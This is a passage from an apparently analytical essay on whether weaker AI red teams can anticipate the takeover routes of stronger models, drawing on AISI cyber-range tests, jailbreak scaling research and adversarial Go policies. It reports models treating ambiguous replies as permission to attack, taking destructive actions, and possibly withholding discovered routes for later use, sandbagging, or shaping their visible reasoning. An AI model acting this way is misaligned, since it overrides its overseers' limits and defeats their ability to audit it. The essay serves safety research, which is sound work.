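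The models also behaved in qualitatively different ways. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An analyst who studied only these two older models would have found no example of a model acting on ambiguous permission, however many runs they examined, so the tree would have omitted this behaviour.

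The models' ranking depends on the test. OpenAI reports that in realistic browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, including bypassing controls. This is compatible with AISI's result because the settings are so different, but together the two results rule out a single density ratio for this pair of models. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its result, since a model that noticed signs of a simulation might have behaved differently than it would in the real world.

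### A network that the older model never solved

AISI has also run a test in which the older model found nothing. AISI and the security company SpecterOps built the practice network, called Zero Energy, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike AISI's 32-step network, Zero Energy has no planted route. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI's conclusion that the models identified "attack paths that we did not intentionally place".

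Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated fault cut one other run short. Sol never reached the goal.

A team that used Sol as its stand-in would have had no successful runs, so its Good–Turing estimate would have been zero divided by zero. The team would probably have concluded that the network was secure. By Kaur's reasoning, Sol's failures were very weak evidence of security, because Sol seems to have had little chance of finding a route.

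According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the Astra models ran experiments, combined what they had learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier practice networks. The difference between Sol and Astra may therefore have been hard to predict from easier tests, where both models could rely on familiar methods.

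The routes used in this test might not work on a real company's network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had automated protection but no people defending it, and some Windows protections were off for technical reasons. An error in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect. But these conditions don't explain why Astra succeeded where Sol failed, provided that Sol faced them too.

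### Attack success and the capability gap

Two or three models are too few to establish a trend. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested over 600 pairs of models, with one model in each pair trying to jailbreak the other. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

The attackers were 22 open-weight models modified so that they no longer refused to take part. The 29 targets included both open-weight models and closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The attackers used four automated methods that imitate how people write jailbreaks. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. For each pair of attacker and target, Panfilov and colleagues recorded the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked, and kept the result from the best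 method. They measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam.

On average, an attacker's success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. Against any one target, success followed an S-shaped curve. To draw it, Panfilov and colleagues defined the capability gap between attacker and target as

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

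where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). The curve is then

logit(success rate) = kδ + b

The median curve across most of the targets has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, and it gives these predictions:

| Gap between attacker and target (δ) | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| +1 (attacker ahead) | 72% |
| 0 (equal) | 31% |
| −1 (target ahead) | 7% |
| −2 | 1.4% |

The curve that Panfilov and colleagues drew for the Qwen2.5 models also fitted closed reasoning models they had left out when drawing it. Four early Llama models did not fit the trend because they resisted even much stronger attackers. Panfilov and colleagues think unusually heavy safety training may be the reason. Later Llama models followed the trend. A target's exam score is therefore a poor guide to its defences if its developer has put special effort into them.

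The gap in this experiment is between an attacker and its target, whereas a stand-in's weakness is a gap between two attackers. A low success rate against a strong target doesn't by itself show that the red team is a bad substitute, because the real attacker might do just as badly. But the curve can be used to compare two attackers. If a stand-in with score s and a real attacker with score a face the same target, subtracting one equation from the other gives

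logit(real attacker's success) − logit(stand-in's success) = k × [logit(a) − logit(s)]

Suppose the stand-in scores 62%, about the same as the strongest attacker in the experiment, and the real attacker scores 80%. The real attacker's odds of success are then about 4.7 times the stand-in's, whatever the target's score. Against a target that also scores 80%, the stand-in would succeed 9% of the time and the real attacker 31%.

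This calculation applies the curve to an attacker stronger than any Panfilov and colleagues tested. It also predicts only how often the two attackers succeed, and they could succeed equally often by completely different routes. A defender could use it to decide how much to distrust a low success rate, but not to fill in W.

Panfilov and colleagues also found that attackers' success was more closely related to their scores on social-science questions than on science and mathematics. They speculate that good attackers draw on psychological insight and persuasiveness, though a correlation can't establish this. If they are right, a stand-in chosen for technical skill could be a poor substitute on routes to takeover that depend on persuading people. The experiment tested persuasion only on language models, so its numbers don't apply to officials or customers.

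### Making up for a weaker red team

A weaker red team can have advantages that the real attacker lacks. It can make thousands of attempts without getting caught, its owners can show it the defender's plans, and people can help it when it gets stuck.

The value of more attempts is easy to calculate. If the real attacker completes a route with probability a on each run, and the red team does so with probability b, the red team needs

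ln(1 − a) / ln(1 − b)

independent runs to match one run by the attacker. With the rates from AISI's simulation, Sol needs about five runs for each of Astra's. This would be a cheap way to compensate for an older model. Larger budgets for each run may help too, since AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes how difficult a task it can complete.

More attempts don't help if the red team has no chance of succeeding, or if its runs keep failing for the same reason. Testers often can't tell no chance from a small one, but they can look at how far the failed runs got. Another hundred runs may well produce a success if the red team reaches a different point each time, but if every run stops at the same step, the red team probably lacks something that more runs won't supply.

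Inside knowledge may make up for a red team's weakness. AEGIS, which started with administrator access, completed whole chains of attacks on a network where two agents without inside knowledge had stalled, although it also differed from them in other ways. Such knowledge can replace discovery, but not the skill to use what has been discovered. The error in the router's settings on Zero Energy was a form of inside help, and if Sol also received that help, it wasn't enough.

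Human helpers can go further and carry out a step for the red team. In a simulated company, a tester could declare that the red team has invented a valuable technology and let it continue from there. Harp and colleagues' placeholder actions do the same for a planner. The red team can then explore a route it could never complete on its own, and the analysts learn what would become possible if a stronger system could manage the missing step. But testers can only grant abilities they have thought of, so routes that depend on a future system's unanticipated abilities remain hidden.

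People have also discovered some jailbreak strategies that automated methods tend not to produce, and these worked on many models, according to Panfilov and colleagues. But their curve predicts that human attacks will work less and less often as models pass an exam score of 89.8%, the score they assumed for a human red-teamer. Human help is therefore most valuable while the helpers still understand what the stronger system could do.

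### When one safeguard covers several routes

A defender can block a route without knowing about it. A locked door stops burglars whose plans nobody has imagined, provided they all need to go through it. The unseen routes may be similar enough to the known ones that the same safeguards would stop both.

The NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy test relies on this idea. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC told organisations to take services off the internet if they don't need to be there, protect administrators' accounts, watch for suspicious activity, and make sure they can isolate and recover a compromised system. None of these measures depends on knowing which route Astra took.

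Let c be the share of the real attacker's missing mass that existing safeguards would block anyway. What remains is at most

W × red team's missing mass × (1 − c)

With W = 5, a missing mass of 9% and c = 80%, the exposed share is at most 9%, instead of 45%. Analysts can estimate c for the red team by setting aside some of the routes it found, designing safeguards from the rest, and testing whether those safeguards also stop the routes set aside. Wallace and colleagues did something similar with GPT-5.6, and found that its training carried over to attacks not included in that training, but unevenly.

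The estimate of c may be too high for a stronger attacker, because all the routes in the test came from the red team. A route that only the stronger attacker can find might have little in common with those routes. An attacker that chooses its route would also look for one that avoids the general safeguards, which would make the average value of c irrelevant.

In the takeover tree, safeguards against stolen computing power and unauthorised access could stop many routes in the seizure branch, including some that nobody has listed. They would not stop handover, where people willingly give the systems control. General safeguards are more promising against unlisted routes within a branch than across branches, so analysts need at least one example of each main kind of route before relying on such safeguards.

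### Weak programs that beat superhuman Go players

In the board game Go, weak attackers have found ways to defeat much stronger opponents. The program KataGo plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it, which won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

Even amateurs could beat the attacker at Go. It beat KataGo by leading it into positions where a large group of KataGo's stones formed a ring. KataGo misjudged how safe the group was and didn't protect it in time. The method also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and people who studied it could use it to beat the programs without a computer's help. The weakness had remained despite the enormous number of games KataGo played against itself in training and the attention of expert players.

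This result is encouraging for anyone with a weak red team, because an attacker's general ability was a very poor guide to its success. Panfilov and colleagues allow for this exception when they warn that special training could make a weak model a strong attacker. GPT-Red's lead over the model it was built from is another example.

The attacker in Go practised against an unchanging copy of KataGo over a huge number of games, each of which ended with a clear result. A red team searching for takeover routes couldn't practise that way. The experiment shows that an attacker weaker than its target can find a route that experts missed, but it doesn't show that a weak attacker would find every route open to a stronger one.

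The attempts to repair KataGo are also relevant to general safeguards. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024): training KataGo on hand-made positions that show the weakness, alternating for many rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, and building a Go program with a different kind of neural network.

Some of the three defences stopped the attacks researchers already knew about, but newly trained attackers defeated all of them. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring, so the defences failed even against routes that closely resembled the known one.

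KataGo learned to handle particular rings of stones, but apparently not the general principle. A defence that works against one route may therefore fail against another that looks similar to a person. A physical or legal barrier might generalise better than training, since a system without access to a bank account can't spend the money in it, whatever its plan. Defenders should be most cautious where the safeguard is itself a trained model, such as an AI monitor, and should test each repair with a newly trained attacker rather than the old one.

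### A red team that withholds what it finds

A red team can also be a poor stand-in because it doesn't report everything it could find. Safety training may be one reason. Models that have had it typically refuse to help with red-teaming, so Panfilov and colleagues had to use modified attackers. A refusal is easy to see, but a model might also avoid certain ideas without saying so. More worryingly, a model might hide a route to keep it available for its own use later.

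Withholding routes can make a search look more complete. Suppose the red team in the simulated company hides nine of the 18 routes that appeared only once. The analysts then see nine single appearances in 191 runs, and their estimate of the missing mass falls from 9% to under 5%. The routes missing from their list actually account for about 13.5% of the red team's successes, which is the original 9% plus 4.5% from the nine hidden runs. If the attacker they fear is the model itself, it would presumably choose one of the hidden routes, and the true chance of an attack by a route missing from the list would be 100%.

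Comparing two searchers reveals the routes the first one hid only if the second reports them, and a second copy of the same model may hide the same routes. Planted routes are also an unreliable test if the model can recognise them, because it can report all of them and still hide every other route it finds.

Models may be able to recognise tests of this kind. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment, and despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of its staff. Reading a model's written reasoning may also fail to reveal that it intends to withhold information. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI found Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its written reasoning.

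Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in a test. AISI evaluated ten ways of detecting it in an auditing game, where one team prepared models that underperformed on purpose and another team tried to identify them but couldn't do so reliably. Training the models on a correct example of the task brought out their hidden ability, but testers don't have a correct example of an unlisted takeover route.

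Some precautions don't depend on detecting an agent's intention to hide routes. Testers can record everything the agent does and extract the routes themselves, so that it can't succeed in secret. The agent could still avoid trying a route, or mention it only in reasoning that nobody sees. Testers can also use red teams from several developers, since models with different training are less likely to hide the same routes.

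A weaker model may be too limited to plan to withhold routes, which makes its reports easier to trust, but it also lists fewer routes. A stronger model could list more and is better able to hide some of them. Analysts can use both and look closely at routes that only the weaker model reported. The stronger model should have found most of these, so if it repeatedly misses routes well within its ability, it may be withholding them.

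### Testing the stand-in on past models

Analysts can't yet compare today's red teams with a system capable of takeover, but they can compare older models with newer ones. In a backtest, they would have an older model search an environment and list the routes it finds. They would then run a newer model in the same environment and calculate

coverage = newer model's successful runs that use a listed route / all its successful runs

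Suppose the older model produces the same list of 40 routes and an estimated missing mass of 9%. The newer model then succeeds 200 times, and 130 of those runs use a route on the list. Coverage is 65%, so 35% of the newer model's successes use routes that the older model never listed. For the earlier inequality to hold, W must be at least 35/9, or about 3.9. With the backtest, W can be based on a measurement instead of a guess, at least for these two models and this environment.

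Analysts should also count routes, because a newer model might use one familiar route in most of its runs and still be capable of using a dozen others. If the newer model used 50 routes and 30 were on the older model's list, the older model had anticipated 60% of them. For an attacker that chooses its route, the best test is to block all 40 listed routes before the newer model starts. The newer model's success rate then shows how much protection the list provided.

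To keep the procedure fair, the analysts should finalize the older model's list before they run the newer model, and make sure the newer model hasn't seen it. Both models should have the same tools and access. Whoever decides whether two routes are the same shouldn't know which model produced which, since a generous judge could raise the coverage by counting a new route as a match for an old one.

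The environment must also be hard enough to reveal differences between the models. If it contains an easy route, both models will take it, and coverage will be close to 100%. On Zero Energy, Sol would have listed no complete routes, so it would have covered none of the two Astra models' 23 successful runs. But Sol may have found many of the individual steps, so analysts should calculate coverage for steps as well. A list of nearly every step would still be valuable, because a planner could try to combine them.

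No one seems to have run a full backtest of this kind, but AISI's simulation with Astra comes close for a single route. The simulation drew on earlier incidents, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack during AISI's own incident in July. The simulation showed that Astra would carry out a similar kind of attack, so behaviour seen in one model had correctly suggested what to look for in a later model from another company.

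But AISI chose that route because a model had already attempted it, so the result can't show how many of Astra's routes were new. Help Net Security quotes AISI as calling the search for failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

Much of the material for a backtest may already exist. AISI ran several models on its own research platform and in the tests that led to the July incident. If the records are complete, analysts could extract the routes and compare older models with newer ones without running more attacks. AISI has also released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did, which should make the work quicker.

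With several generations of models, analysts could plot coverage against the capability gap between older and newer models, much as Panfilov and colleagues plotted success against the gap between attacker and target. If coverage fell smoothly from, say, 80% for neighbouring generations to 60% for models two generations apart, analysts could make a cautious guess about the next generation. A sudden drop, like the one on Zero Energy, would make even a short extrapolation unsafe.

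A system capable of takeover may be much further ahead of today's red teams than any model has been ahead of its predecessor, and its most important routes may pass through institutions that no test environment contains. High coverage in a backtest would therefore be weak evidence that today's lists include such a system's routes, but low coverage would be stronger evidence that they don't. A red team that can't anticipate the next model is unlikely to anticipate a much more capable one.
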